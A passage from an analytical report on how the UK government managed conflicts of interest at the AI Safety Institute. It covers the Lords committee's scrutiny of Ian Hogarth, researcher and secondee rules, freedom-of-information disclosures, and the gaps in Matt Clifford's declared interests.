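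| David Krueger, expert researcher | About $2.3 million in grants from funders linked to effective altruism | Had studied under Bengio; had mentored people seeking careers in AI safety |

Only one of these entries raises the possibility that someone held equity in a frontier developer. The Citizens wrote that it was "unclear" whether Christiano had any interest in OpenAI. The question was reasonable, because he was a former OpenAI employee advising a body that would test the company's models. According to Byline Times, DSIT did not answer it. The lack of a reply is not evidence that he had an interest, or that the department had failed to ask him about one.

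The other financial ties are less direct. DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company, which might have made him reluctant to offend them, but this gave him no stake in DeepMind. Google's gifts to Mila could have had a similar effect on Bengio, since the head of an institute usually hopes donors will give again. Both ties could count as perceived conflicts under the Cabinet Office's current definitions. The ServiceNow payment would matter more for an official buying software than for someone advising on tests of frontier models.

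Krueger's grants came from charitable funders, not developers. Byline Times said he had "personally received" the money, but grants of this kind usually pay for research students and equipment, and the article does not show that he gained financially.

The Citizens overstated this evidence when it called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest". It did not identify a decision that any of the ties had influenced, and several of the ties are typical of prominent investors and academics. The Citizens' main complaint was about policy. It believed that people close to large technology companies and effective altruism had led the government to worry about a distant catastrophe instead of present harms such as biased algorithms and election disinformation. Whether or not that is right, a declaration of interests could not settle it, because people would keep their beliefs about which risks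 matter most even if they sold their shares.

The investigation did raise the question of how the government handled the interests of everyone other than the chair, which the Lords had not put to Munby. The Taskforce had stated in its first progress report that all appointments would comply with DSIT's normal policy, almost the same words Munby used to Stowell. Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, but DSIT did not respond to that question or to a general request for comment. So at the end of October 2023, the public knew that a policy covered advisers and researchers but not what it required of them.

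### From the chair's shares to regulatory capture

The committee held its last hearing on 28 November with Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day, Stowell was grateful for her "ongoing dialogue" with the Permanent Secretary about Hogarth's conflicts. She then asked Camrose what his department was doing to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads the officials who oversee it to serve its interests.

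Camrose treated her question as one about competition. He told her the government would not have done a good job if the companies that succeeded in AI were simply the ones that had succeeded before. He proposed to help smaller firms with skills, access to computing power and public trust in AI. He did not describe any check on who advised the department or on how it tested their advice.

Two days later Stowell sent Munby a second *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2023). The committee's report later cited this letter for the argument that more openness at the start would answer many questions about the integrity of the government's AI work and let people from industry discuss their finances "directly and with confidence". Hogarth, for example, had to answer a question about his investments in public while the details were still secret, so he could offer the committee little more than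 his word and Munby's reputation.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The report dealt with regulatory capture and conflicts of interest separately, which is helpful because they need different remedies. A conflict of interest concerns one person's ties, but capture can happen even if nobody has any shares. The committee thought capture might come about through lobbying, or because officials lacked technical knowledge and came to depend on a small group of private-sector experts. It was also worried about groupthink, where a view goes unchallenged because everybody shares it.

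Some of the evidence for this concern came from parties with their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, warned the committee that big developers might use "speculative claims of AI risk" to win protection from competitors. Investors in smaller AI companies would benefit if the government took that warning seriously. The committee noted that people's views on open and closed models partly reflected their own interests. But it also heard about the danger of capture from Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, and its reasoning does not depend on Andreessen Horowitz's motives.

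The committee recommended stronger safeguards in DSIT and the regulators, including measuring how new policies affect competition, "red teaming" (appointing people to attack a proposal before officials adopt it), giving officials more technical training, and publishing proposed technical standards for consultation. These steps would apply to everyone who worked on a policy, whatever they owned. The Institute does not regulate anyone, so it cannot be captured in quite the same way as a regulator that issues licences. However, its methods could become the basis for technical standards, and tests written mainly by former employees of a few developers might reflect those developers' assumptions about what is dangerous.

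### What the committee recommended on conflicts of interest

The committee used Hogarth as its example in the passage on conflicts. It noted that he and his "investment platform" had made extensive investments in businesses directly associated with the policy area he would lead. It cited his own website and an entry for Conjecture on Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups. The government had still not named any of the companies, so the committee was relying on public sources.

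The committee wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in government policy. The disclaimer mattered because the same report criticised those changes, arguing that ministers had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety. It was weaker than a finding that no link existed, since the committee had not investigated how the government made each decision.

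Members had also discussed the arrangements with Munby in private and were "reassured by the seriousness" with which the government treated the issue. They praised Hogarth's commitment to public service and acknowledged that it had cost him money and brought him more scrutiny. The committee wanted the government to recruit from industry. It expected outside expertise to become more important, accepted that some conflicts were inevitable, and commended private-sector leaders who took public posts at their own expense.

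The committee criticised the government for setting no deadline for publicly confirming that the mitigations were complete, and for publishing too little about what kind of mitigations they were. It recommended "greater transparency measures for high-profile roles in AI", including more high-level information about the types of mitigation and "a public statement within six months of appointment" confirming that they were complete.

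The committee accepted that privacy had to be balanced against transparency, and did not ask for a full register of interests. The government could have met its request without naming a company, revealing the size of a stake or publishing the joint statement. For example, it could have said publicly that an appointee had finished selling some holdings by a given date and would stay out of certain decisions because of other holdings.

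The time limit would have been harder to meet, since someone with private shares might need more than six months to sell them. The committee did not explain what should happen in that case. A sensible version of the rule would require the department to state at six months which kinds of mitigation were unfinished and what the appointee was staying out of until they were complete. The second disclosure would probably be more useful, because it covers the period when the conflict is greatest.

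If the limit had applied to Hogarth, it would have expired in December 2023, two months before the committee proposed it. The limit would probably not have applied to the researchers who ran the tests. The committee did not define a "high-profile" role, but the term fits a chair or director much better than one of several dozen technical staff. Its report contained no separate recommendation about researchers' equity.

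Press accounts slightly overstated the passage. The committee had warned that the perception of conflicts "risks undermining confidence" in the government's work. Computer Weekly, a trade publication, reported that the perception was already undermining confidence. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, described a six-month follow-up for private-sector experts in policy-making roles, a group that could include many more people than the high-profile appointees the committee had in mind.

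### The government's answer and Stowell's objection

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, sent the committee the government's response with a letter dated 17 April 2024, and it was published on 2 May. Donelan (2024) gave a single three-paragraph answer to the seven conclusions and recommendations in the committee's chapter on open and closed models, and one paragraph concerned conflicts of interest. The government agreed that protecting the integrity of its work was important. It said that everyone who joined the Institute's Research Unit had to declare any conflicts, which it would then mitigate under a process the Permanent Secretary had agreed.

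This was more specific than Munby's letter to the committee. It made clear to the public that the Institute's researchers, not just its chair, had to make declarations. It also partly answered the question Byline Times had asked six months earlier. By then the Institute had hired 30 technical experts, including leading figures from industry, so the rule covered three times as many people as Hogarth had hired by the previous September.

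The government's statement left out a good deal, however. It covered people joining the Research Unit but not the advisory board, or officials elsewhere in the Institute who dealt with developers, though other rules may have covered them. It also referred to declaring "conflicts" instead of interests. Read literally, that would leave recruits to decide for themselves whether their old shares were a conflict, when the point of a declaration is to let somebody else decide. This may just be loose drafting in a short paragraph, and it does not show what recruits had to declare on the Institute's form. The government also did not say whether any researcher had sold equity or stayed out of a test.

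The government also did not respond to the proposal for a public statement within six months, and gave no reason for leaving it out.

Stowell (2024) replied on the day the response came out. Most of her letter was about copyright, and she called the government's record on it "inadequate and deteriorating". She was also disappointed that ministers had made no public commitment to stronger governance against regulatory capture, which she said "needs to go beyond declaring interests". She argued that even an unfounded perception that technology leaders were close to AI policymakers could do lasting damage to public trust. She asked for more explicit commitments on how the government would decide AI policy and standards.

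Her objection is a good one about capture. Suppose the Institute hired ten researchers from the same developer, and all of them declared and sold their shares. None would have a financial reason to favour the company, but they might still share its view of which risks deserved testing, and no form would reveal that. Baroness Harding had made a related point to Hogarth at the hearing in September 2023, noting that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. He replied that the board was unfinished and that national security came first.

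The government did address this point elsewhere in its response. Donelan agreed with the committee that the Institute needed a diverse range of skills, and promised to appoint more "sociotechnical experts", who study how technology and society affect each other. She also cited the Institute's work with ethicists and societal researchers. Hiring people from different backgrounds is a plausible remedy for groupthink, and Stowell did not mention it in her passage on capture. But it is less demanding than the structured challenge the committee had proposed, because staff can ignore new colleagues more easily than a formal review.

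Stowell did not repeat the request for a public statement within six months. Her letter moved the argument from what individuals owned to how the government made policy, which took pressure off the question of whether Hogarth had finished selling. The department's comment to the press did not clarify either issue. In Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*, a DSIT spokesperson defended the government's policies on copyright, competition and research funding but did not mention conflicts of interest.

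Donelan wrote to Stowell again on 16 May, and the committee published the letter on 23 May, according to UK Parliament. The Prime Minister had called a general election the day before, and Donelan's party lost it in July. The next letter on the inquiry's list is from the committee's chair to Munby, dated 29 October 2024.

### Which requests the government had met

Stowell's original request for an account of how the department was managing Hogarth's conflicts partly succeeded. Munby gave the committee a written summary and discussed the matter with it in private. Private scrutiny lets peers ask about sensitive details that a department would not put in a public letter, but the public has to rely on the committee's impression. The committee reported that the government took the issue seriously, which does not establish whether the mitigations worked. It did not record whether Munby had shown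 it the signed joint statement.

The public got less information. It had known about the promised sales since June 2023. Munby's letter added that each holding had its own mitigation, but did not explain any mitigations other than sales. The request for high-level information about them so remained largely unmet until DSIT published the register entry in October 2024, ten months after Hogarth's deadline under the committee's proposal.

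The government's response of 2 May 2024 did not commit to the formal safeguards against capture that the committee had suggested. It confirmed that researchers had to declare conflicts of interest, but gave no figures or examples. The Citizens' question about Christiano remained unanswered in public, as did the question about Plural that Stowell had asked at the first hearing.

The request to confirm that Hogarth's mitigations were complete would have been the easiest to satisfy. Telling Parliament whether they were complete would have taken one sentence in the response and would not have required disclosing a company, a buyer or a price.

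## What researchers and secondees were asked to do

In May 2024 the government told the House of Lords that everyone joining the Institute's Research Unit had to declare conflicts of interest. Earlier, on 13 December 2023, Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked Donelan and Munby how they managed conflicts in the Institute's leadership team, including among people other than Hogarth. Their answers, in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), seem to be the fullest public account of how DSIT treated recruits below the chair.

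Donelan argued that anyone expert enough for this work would "naturally" have some conflicts, because so few people understood the field. Munby explained that DSIT first defined the scope of the Taskforce's work, then compared each person's holdings with it. She had gone through every line of Hogarth's portfolio herself, and she told the committee about his pricing rule ten months before DSIT published it. DSIT would "scale that approach" for other members, though it was "not identical for every individual", partly because their exposure to policy differed. DSIT had also built a conflicts team dedicated to the Taskforce so that new people could start quickly.

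"Scale" could mean that DSIT asked everyone the same questions but spent longer on people with large portfolios, or that it asked less of junior staff. Exposure to policy would be a poor measure of a tester's conflict of interest, because a tester who never advises a minister may still decide how hard to test a model's safeguards. But Munby gave policy exposure only as an example, and DSIT may also have considered access to models.

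Long Bailey asked whether the department would publish declarations for the leadership team. Munby said it would not go beyond its normal practice. When Long Bailey objected that MPs just had to take Munby's word for it, Munby agreed that the process usually worked that way in government.

The Permanent Secretary's answers and the Cabinet Office guidance suggest that a typical recruit declared their interests before receiving an offer, and that a manager, probably with help from the conflicts team, agreed any mitigations. The current guidance is later than the first hires, however. Under *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, the manager should record the reasons for the decision, so the Institute ought to have a written record for each recruit who declared something relevant. The Permanent Secretary agreed the process and was accountable for its results,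 but nothing public suggests that she went through researchers' portfolios as she had Hogarth's.

No known public document sets a general rule that researchers must sell shares in frontier developers or stay off tests of a former employer's models. Such a rule could still exist in the Institute's internal guidance or in DSIT's normal conflicts policy, which the department does not appear to have published. Munby had told the Lords that this policy covered all Taskforce appointments, but also said that the approach differed between individuals, which makes a blanket rule less likely, at least in 2023.

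A little evidence of how DSIT handles conflicts of interest comes from a role outside the Institute. The managing partner of the government's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in AI companies, stays out of decisions that may involve a real or perceived conflict. A minister called this "standard practice" in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. If the Institute followed the same practice, a researcher with equity in a developer would at least have stayed out of decisions about that developer.

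### What the job adverts cover

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* is a 2026 advert for its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. It covers criminal record checks, security vetting, a database of officials dismissed for fraud, and the Civil Service Code, but not equity in developers, declarations of interests or recusal. The application form has fields for a CV and a cover letter but no question about shares. The Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes the skills tests, interviews and vetting, and doesn't mention interests either.

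This is weak evidence about what recruits had to do. Employers rarely mention every form in an advert, and under the Cabinet Office guidance only successful candidates need to declare interests. Departments should, under the same guidance, tell candidates during recruitment that they will explore possible conflicts before making an offer, but the Institute may do this in an interview or a letter.

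Other parts of government raise the matter earlier. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024), for a scheme that brings outside technologists into departments, requires applicants to declare relevant interests when they apply. These include private shareholdings, previous jobs and any overlap between the applicant's normal role and the new one. Early notice would be particularly useful to someone leaving a frontier developer. An engineer who must exercise their share options within a few months of resigning would want to know beforehand whether the Institute will make them sell the shares.

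The advert is better evidence of how hard recusal could be. Some of the red team work directly with developers' safety teams, and others test safety measures in partnership with developers, so a recruit could soon be dealing with former colleagues. For some tests, though, a developer may not know who the testers are. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), developers agreed not to keep logs of the Institute's tests on their servers and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, to stop companies from watching the tests and adjusting their models to pass. A developer might therefore not notice if one of its shareholders ran a test, so the Institute would have to catch the conflict itself.

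### Pay and what recruits give up

The red team advert offers salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 across five levels. Each salary combines ordinary civil service base pay with a "technical allowance", which makes up nearly half the total at the top level. The Institute also pays 28.97% of base pay into a pension, worth about £21,600 a year at the top level. The £145,000 ceiling may be related to HM Treasury's *Senior Pay Guidance 2023*, which required a Treasury minister to approve any appointment paying £150,000 or more.

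Hogarth told the Lords in 2023 that private companies were offering his candidates ten times as much to stay. If that ratio still held, a recruit on £145,000 would be turning down about £1.45 million a year. The comparison is rough, because much of the pay at AI developers is equity, and nobody knows in advance what it will be worth.

Most of this sacrifice comes from leaving the developer. A person who leaves normally loses the salary and any unvested equity wherever they go next, and the conflict rules add only the loss from selling vested equity early. But the pay gap strengthens both remaining interests. Old shares can easily be worth more than everything the Institute will pay the recruit, and returning to industry would mean a very large pay rise.

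### Fixed-term hiring without open competition

The civil service must normally fill jobs through fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Institute approached the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024. It wanted specialists who were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission gave it "class approvals", which let a department make several appointments on set conditions without seeking approval for each.

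The Commission describes safeguards including technical and behavioural interviews, regular reporting, monitoring, and publication of the higher-paid appointments. None of these covers candidates' interests. This may not be a gap, because the Commission's job is to protect fair selection and the department is responsible for handling conflicts of interest. But fast hiring leaves the department less time to do so. A candidate can declare shares in a private company within a week, but probably can't find out in that time whether the company will allow a sale. DSIT's conflicts team would have helped with this.

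The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 Institute recruits, all on 24-month temporary appointments, including engineers, researchers and the heads of testing and alignment. These recruits will probably be looking for their next job while they are still testing models, unlike permanent officials, who may go years without thinking about another employer. The companies that make those models are obvious places to look.

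The list covers people whose grade or salary matches the second tier of the Senior Civil Service, which is director level. Some of the researchers probably qualified on salary alone, since the highest base pay in the 2026 advert is £74,605. A researcher could therefore be paid like a director without being in the grades that must confirm their declarations every year. Such a researcher could also face a shorter period of restrictions after leaving, because the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply for two years to senior civil servants and their equivalents but for only one year to grades below them.

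The Commission publishes these recruits' names and job titles, but not their former employers or interests. Less is public about lower-paid staff. DSIT's *Response* to questions about its appointments since July 2024 confirms that many of its recent exceptions were short-term technical staff at the Institute. A second *Response*, covering July and August 2024, lists technical staff at the Institute but withholds their names as personal data, so outsiders can't check whether those people came from developers or what they owned.

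### The terms of a secondment

According to Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments*, secondees normally stay on their home organisation's payroll and contract for up to two years, while the department reimburses their pay. The Crown Commercial Service's *Secondment Agreement*, a government guide with template contracts, advises departments not to reimburse bonuses. The department directs the secondee's daily work, and the home organisation still handles matters linked to pay, including performance management.

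A frontier developer could therefore fund a bonus for its own secondee, whose stock in the company would probably keep vesting while they tested its models. Selling the shares they already had would not help for long, because more would vest. The Institute would have to keep the secondee away from the developer's models, and arguably from its rivals' models too.

Secondees must follow civil service rules on conduct, confidentiality and security, and the Official Secrets Acts apply to them. The Crown Commercial Service also tells them to avoid conflicts that would "cause embarrassment" to either organisation. This test is narrower than the one for civil servants, because a subtle bias in a tester's choices may never embarrass anyone. Government Digital and Data applies the Civil Service Management Code to its own secondees, which lets a department order the sale of shares. It is unknown whether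 the Institute's secondment agreements also apply the code.

Who owns the results also depends on the agreement. Under UK copyright law, an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their job, and a secondee's employer is still the home organisation. DSIT's AI regulation team has accepted outside ownership before, in an agreement with the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), an independent research body. Under that agreement, the research body owned new intellectual property from a joint project and the team received a permanent free licence. The AI Security Institute was not involved. The same terms would be a bad idea for a developer's secondee, because the developer could end up owning tests designed for its own models.

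Government Digital and Data's secondees must keep what they learned confidential after they return to their employer, and the Business Appointment Rules can restrict their work for up to two years. But a secondee who returns to their previous role does not normally have to apply for permission, because the secondment agreement should already have dealt with the risks. The rules are therefore weakest where the Institute would most need them, because an engineer who returned to a developer would know how the government tests the developer's models, and perhaps what the Institute had found in a competitor's. Any limits on the engineer's work would depend on what the agreement said before the secondment began.

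### Who sent secondees in 2023 and 2024

The only secondees to the Taskforce or the Institute in those years whose employer is known came from a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its first progress report that the project's co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, would join on secondment to develop tests of models' effects on society. The project was not a frontier developer, but Anthropic, which was, published joint research with it in October 2023 on letting members of the public help write a model's rules.

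The same report mentions researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft, but does not describe them as secondees. The trade association techUK's (2024) summary of the next progress report likewise describes a new colleague from OpenAI as a recruit. The Taskforce also had partner organisations. These included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security company Trail of Bits, whose project lead had previously run a safety evaluation at OpenAI. The partners' staff did not necessarily become Taskforce appointees, so DSIT's conflicts policy may not have covered them.

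DSIT as a whole had other secondees. One worked on AI policy in the summer of 2024, but DSIT did not name the person or the employer, and listed the post separately from the Institute's technical staff. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty sent staff to the department, but not that any of them worked at the Institute. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament that the department had taken no secondees from four political think tanks since July 2024, in answer to a question that did not mention AI developers.

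There is no public record of a frontier developer sending a secondee to the Institute in 2023 or 2024. There also seems to be no complete public list of its secondees, so nobody outside government can rule out such a secondment.

### A hypothetical engineer with unsold shares

This case is invented, as are all its figures except the salary. An engineer leaves a private frontier developer with vested shares valued at £300,000 in the last funding round. The developer must approve any transfer of the shares, and its next staff share sale is nine months away. The Institute offers the engineer a two-year post at £115,000 a year in a team of eight. The team will soon have ten working days, or 80 person-days, to test the developer's next model.

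| Step | Cost to the engineer | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Some privacy and paperwork | A manager's time, and perhaps a later start |
| Sale | Any later rise in value: £600,000 before tax if the shares triple | None once the sale is complete, but the candidate may turn down the job |
| Reassignment | The work they came to do, at least for a while | A vacancy, or weeks of handover if someone swaps places |
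| Recusal from this test | Little money, but less interesting work | 10 of the 80 person-days, and the person who knows the company best |

The declaration needs to include the company's name, the number of shares, whether the engineer also has options, who must approve a transfer and when the next sale is likely. The manager would then find an actual conflict, which the Institute must remove before the engineer works on the test.

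A sale would remove the financial conflict most completely, but the engineer can't sell yet. It could also be by far the most expensive step. If the shares tripled after the sale, the engineer would have missed a gain of £600,000, more than two and a half times the £230,000 that the Institute will pay over the two years. If the company failed instead, selling would have saved the engineer £300,000.

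The Institute could copy the chair's pricing rule and let the engineer keep only what the shares were worth on joining. If they sold for £450,000 at the staff sale, the engineer would have to give up £150,000, well over a year's salary. Nothing public suggests that the Institute has applied this rule to researchers. It would be hard to justify for someone who had not worked on the company's models since joining, because they would have had little chance to influence the price.

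Recusal is immediate and puts almost no burden on the engineer. The team loses an eighth of its time on the model, but the loss can be much larger for specialised work. If only the engineer and one colleague know how to attack a model's safeguards, the time for that work falls by half, from 20 person-days to 10. The recusal must also cover planning the tests, reading the draft results and wording the findings, which is awkward in a team of eight people who talk all day. Extending the recusal to rivals' models would leave the engineer with hardly any of the job.

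Reassignment would probably work better for the first nine months. The engineer could build software that the Institute uses to test every company's models, which offers less room to favour one of them. Colleagues should still check for tests that happen to suit the old employer. Swapping people between teams would have been difficult in May 2024, when the Institute had just over 30 technical researchers, but it should be easier with more than 100 technical staff.

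The engineer could then sell their shares at the staff sale and join the testing team, starting with other companies' models because they would still have friends at the developer. The Institute should put this plan in writing, with a review date, before the engineer resigns from the developer. If the developer cancelled or postponed the sale, the two-year appointment could end before the engineer was free to test the models they had been hired to test.

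## What was published and what was withheld, from October 2024

Most of what the public knows about financial interests at the Institute comes from documents that DSIT published over nine days in October 2024. The documents followed a Freedom of Information request on 12 September for papers about two shareholders in Faculty, the AI consultancy in which Hogarth had once invested. One was Saul Klein, an investor who had left DSIT's board in August. The other was Matt Clifford, co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First and vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board. Clifford had just finished leading the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a government review of how Britain could make more use of AI.

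The requester asked for both men's declarations of interests, including separate ones from Clifford for the Institute and the review. The requester also asked for correspondence with the Permanent Secretary and the number of potential conflicts officials had found in Clifford's case.

DSIT replied on 10 October, the last of the 20 working days the Act allows. It published Clifford's declaration that day, citing the wider public interest, and released his appointment letter with some personal details blacked out. It held no correspondence with Klein about his declaration and no total of Clifford's conflicts. It referred the requester to its annual report for Klein's interests, but annual reports do not always show shareholdings. DSIT's *Accountability report* for the next year listed Klein as a director of Faculty but did not show whether he owned shares in it.

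On 14 October DSIT collected its registers of interests for appointees, boards and committees on one web page. It added Hogarth's entry on 18 October, 16 months after his appointment. The request had not mentioned Hogarth, and DSIT did not explain the timing, but it would have been awkward to publish the vice-chair's interests without the chair's. Reporters at the regulatory news service MLex noticed the entry the same day. *Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December* (Krupa and Hersey, 2024) focused on the end date of his term.

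A year earlier, Munby had refused to publish her joint statement with Hogarth because it was commercially sensitive. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has still published only the statement's "principal requirements". It was probably willing to publish those because Hogarth had finished selling shares by then. DSIT has since logged one change to Hogarth's entry, for his reappointment, whereas it logged a sale by Clifford as a separate update.

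Baroness Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October, and the Communications and Digital Committee published the letter the next morning. Her two earlier letters to Munby in the inquiry were about conflicts of interest and openness, so this one probably was too. The letter is the last item on UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications, which includes no reply.

On 21 November, Stowell opened the House of Lords debate on the Communications and Digital Committee's report. She warned again about regulatory capture, then said she was "pleased" that DSIT had published the conflicts of interest of "key senior figures", and called this a good example to others. In her speech, she did not ask about researchers' interests or about the public statement that her committee had recommended within six months.

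### What DSIT withheld, and on what legal ground

DSIT relied on two exemptions in the Act. One of them, section 21, covers information that the requester can already get elsewhere. DSIT applied it to both declarations, including the one it had put online that day, so the exemption did not stop the requester from seeing Clifford's published interests.

DSIT used section 40(2), which protects personal data about people other than the requester, to withhold the value of an individual's shareholdings, a home address, banking arrangements, and the names and contact details of officials below the Senior Civil Service. Without the values, readers of the register cannot tell a small holding from a large one.

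Under this exemption, a department must withhold personal data if releasing it would breach a data protection principle. DSIT decided that release would be both unlawful and unfair. Unlike many exemptions in the Act, this one does not require a department to weigh secrecy against the public interest. DSIT did have to consider whether anyone's legitimate interest in the information made its release lawful, which involves a similar balance, and it attached its assessment to the reply. Anyone who disagrees with such a decision can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order the department to release the information.

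The request did not ask about researchers' shares, so DSIT did not rule on them. The names it withheld presumably belonged to officials who had dealt with Clifford's paperwork, and most of the Institute's researchers are also below the Senior Civil Service. Since DSIT would not name junior officials in an appointment letter, it is very unlikely to disclose that a named researcher owns shares in Anthropic. Even if it did, it would probably leave out their value.

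Publishing statistics would avoid most of this difficulty. DSIT could say how many of the Institute's staff had declared equity in a frontier developer, how many had sold it, and how many had stayed out of a test. It could report very small numbers as "fewer than five" so that colleagues could not identify anyone. The first count should not be difficult, because the department's database of declarations lists shares as one of eight categories. DSIT does not appear to have published any such figures. The Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by July 2026, when DSIT (2026) issued its annual report. No known public document shows whether a conflict of interest kept any tester away from any of them.

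### Clifford's holdings and the terms he accepted

The declaration of Clifford's shares is much more detailed than Hogarth's entry. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, as updated in February 2025, names about 40 companies he had invested in directly, four more he held through a partnership, and six funds. None of the companies is a frontier developer, though several work in AI, including Helsing, which develops it for military use.

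Publishing both men's interests also lets readers compare them. Clifford had invested in Plural Platform, which appears to be the fund business that Hogarth helps to run. Clifford also owned shares in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chairs, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. These links are common among technology investors and do not show that either man acted improperly. But a vice-chair with money in the chair's fund may be less willing to challenge him. Before October 2024, the public had no government register that showed the connection.

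Clifford's published terms are for a different job, the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, which began on 13 January 2025. They required him to stay out of any discussion or decision in which he had a financial interest, or in which another kind of interest, such as a friendship, might suggest a danger of bias. This recusal is wider than the one in Hogarth's entry, which covers only procurement, but it would be hard to apply strictly because almost any national policy on AI would affect some of Clifford's companies.

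Stricter terms applied to companies that did a significant part of their business in AI applications, model training, safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure. This definition was also wider than the one for Hogarth, and it would probably have covered two companies of which he was a director, Unitary and Oriole Networks. While he was adviser, Clifford had to:

- make no new investments in such companies and stay out of decisions to invest in or sell them;
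- keep his existing holdings the same size unless the Permanent Secretary agreed otherwise in writing;
- stay out of all public procurement decisions;
- leave unchanged his stakes in certain funds, if his share of any one company in the fund was worth more than about £2,500.

The last term sets a cut-off in pounds, which Hogarth's published terms lack. An adviser with £100,000 in a fund invested equally in 50 companies has £2,000 in each, and can add to the investment or withdraw it. If the fund held only 20 companies, the adviser would have £5,000 in each and could do neither.

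Hogarth had to sell his in-scope shares or give up any gain from them, while Clifford could keep nearly all of his if he did not trade them. Such a freeze prevents an adviser from using inside knowledge to buy or sell, but lets them profit if their advice makes AI companies more valuable. If Clifford had sold shares with permission during his appointment, the Permanent Secretary could have stopped him from keeping any gain made since it began. The published terms place no such limit on sales after he left, so he had a financial reason to wait until then to sell.

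Faculty was the exception. Clifford agreed to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell his shares in it, and to discuss next steps with DSIT if he had not sold them within six months. The price could be no higher than when he signed. If the company had been valued in the previous 12 months, he could use that valuation; otherwise he and the company would set a price and discuss it with DSIT. DSIT has not said whether it used a similar method for Hogarth's shares. It recorded Clifford's sale on 24 February 2025, six weeks after his new job began.

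Clifford was also chief executive of Entrepreneur First. He had to stay out of its investment decisions during the appointment and for ten weeks afterwards, and could not give the firm investment advice or advise its in-scope companies. The firm could not invest in any in-scope company that he had advised or coached since his appointment. The Permanent Secretary could release him from these limits by confirming in writing that he knew of no confidential policy of commercial value to the investment. Ten weeks is short, since a new policy can take much longer to become public.

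None of these terms was written for his work at the Institute, and DSIT's register sets out no mitigations for that role, although the requester had asked specifically about it. DSIT did not expect the role to conflict with his job as adviser, and asked him to tell the Permanent Secretary if he thought otherwise. That request covers a conflict between his two public roles, but not one between the Institute's work and his investments.

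### The interests left out of the register

In January 2025 the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale reported, in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, that Clifford's register entry was incomplete. He had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund with investments in AI businesses, in June 2024, a month before he began the government's AI review. According to the newsletter, DSIT first explained the omission by saying he had left, although the fund's website still listed him. Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down that week, after the newsletter began asking questions.

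The headline is misleading, because the newsletter itself reported that Clifford had apparently told DSIT about the role and the department had left it out of the published entry. Clifford said that the role was unpaid and he had attended no meetings and given no advice on any AI company. If so, the role probably had little influence on his review. DSIT still had reason to publish it, because an unpaid role can create loyalties and the fund stood to gain from policies that helped AI companies.

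Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, since another public body published the role. Clifford also chaired ARIA, the government research funder. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024) named his position at Hakluyt Capital in an edition dated 10 October 2024, the day DSIT first published his interests. ARIA does not publish its board members' personal shareholdings, so anyone who wanted to know about both his shares and his role at the fund had to read both registers.

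DSIT had also left out the companies that Entrepreneur First held stakes in, reportedly because the information was commercially sensitive. One was Accurx, which sells messaging software to the NHS. The newsletter found in company filings that Entrepreneur First held about 12% of Accurx on behalf of Clifford and other investors. DSIT had published his unpaid directorship of Accurx but not this stake. Clifford said he had never been involved in health policy that touched on the company's work.

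Two months later the newsletter obtained the list of companies through a freedom-of-information request. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that Clifford had interests in almost 500 technology firms, 449 of them through Entrepreneur First. Counting companies somewhat overstates the conflict, because Entrepreneur First backs many very young companies, Clifford owned only part of the firm, and a small share of a start-up that later fails is worth nothing. But the list also revealed connections that would otherwise have been hard to see. At least eight of the companies were involved in the Startup Coalition, an industry group that had lobbied for a copyright exemption for AI developers, and Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer sat on the group's board.

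In January Sue Hawley, executive director of the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, said the story suggested that the government was not managing its AI adviser's conflicts of interest effectively. In March her colleague George Havenhand said that withholding hundreds of declared interests raised "serious questions" about whether DSIT was managing them robustly. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethics, called the decision not to publish everything a "failure of government".

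DSIT said in its defence in January that Clifford had declared all relevant interests "in full" and that the Permanent Secretary had agreed arrangements to limit the risks, including the sale of some holdings. DSIT had not responded to the second story when the newsletter published it. If the defence is accurate, it answers much of Hawley's criticism, because a department can manage an interest without making it public. But it does not explain why DSIT kept these interests secret. The release of the list also weakens the claim of commercial sensitivity, unless something had changed in the meantime.

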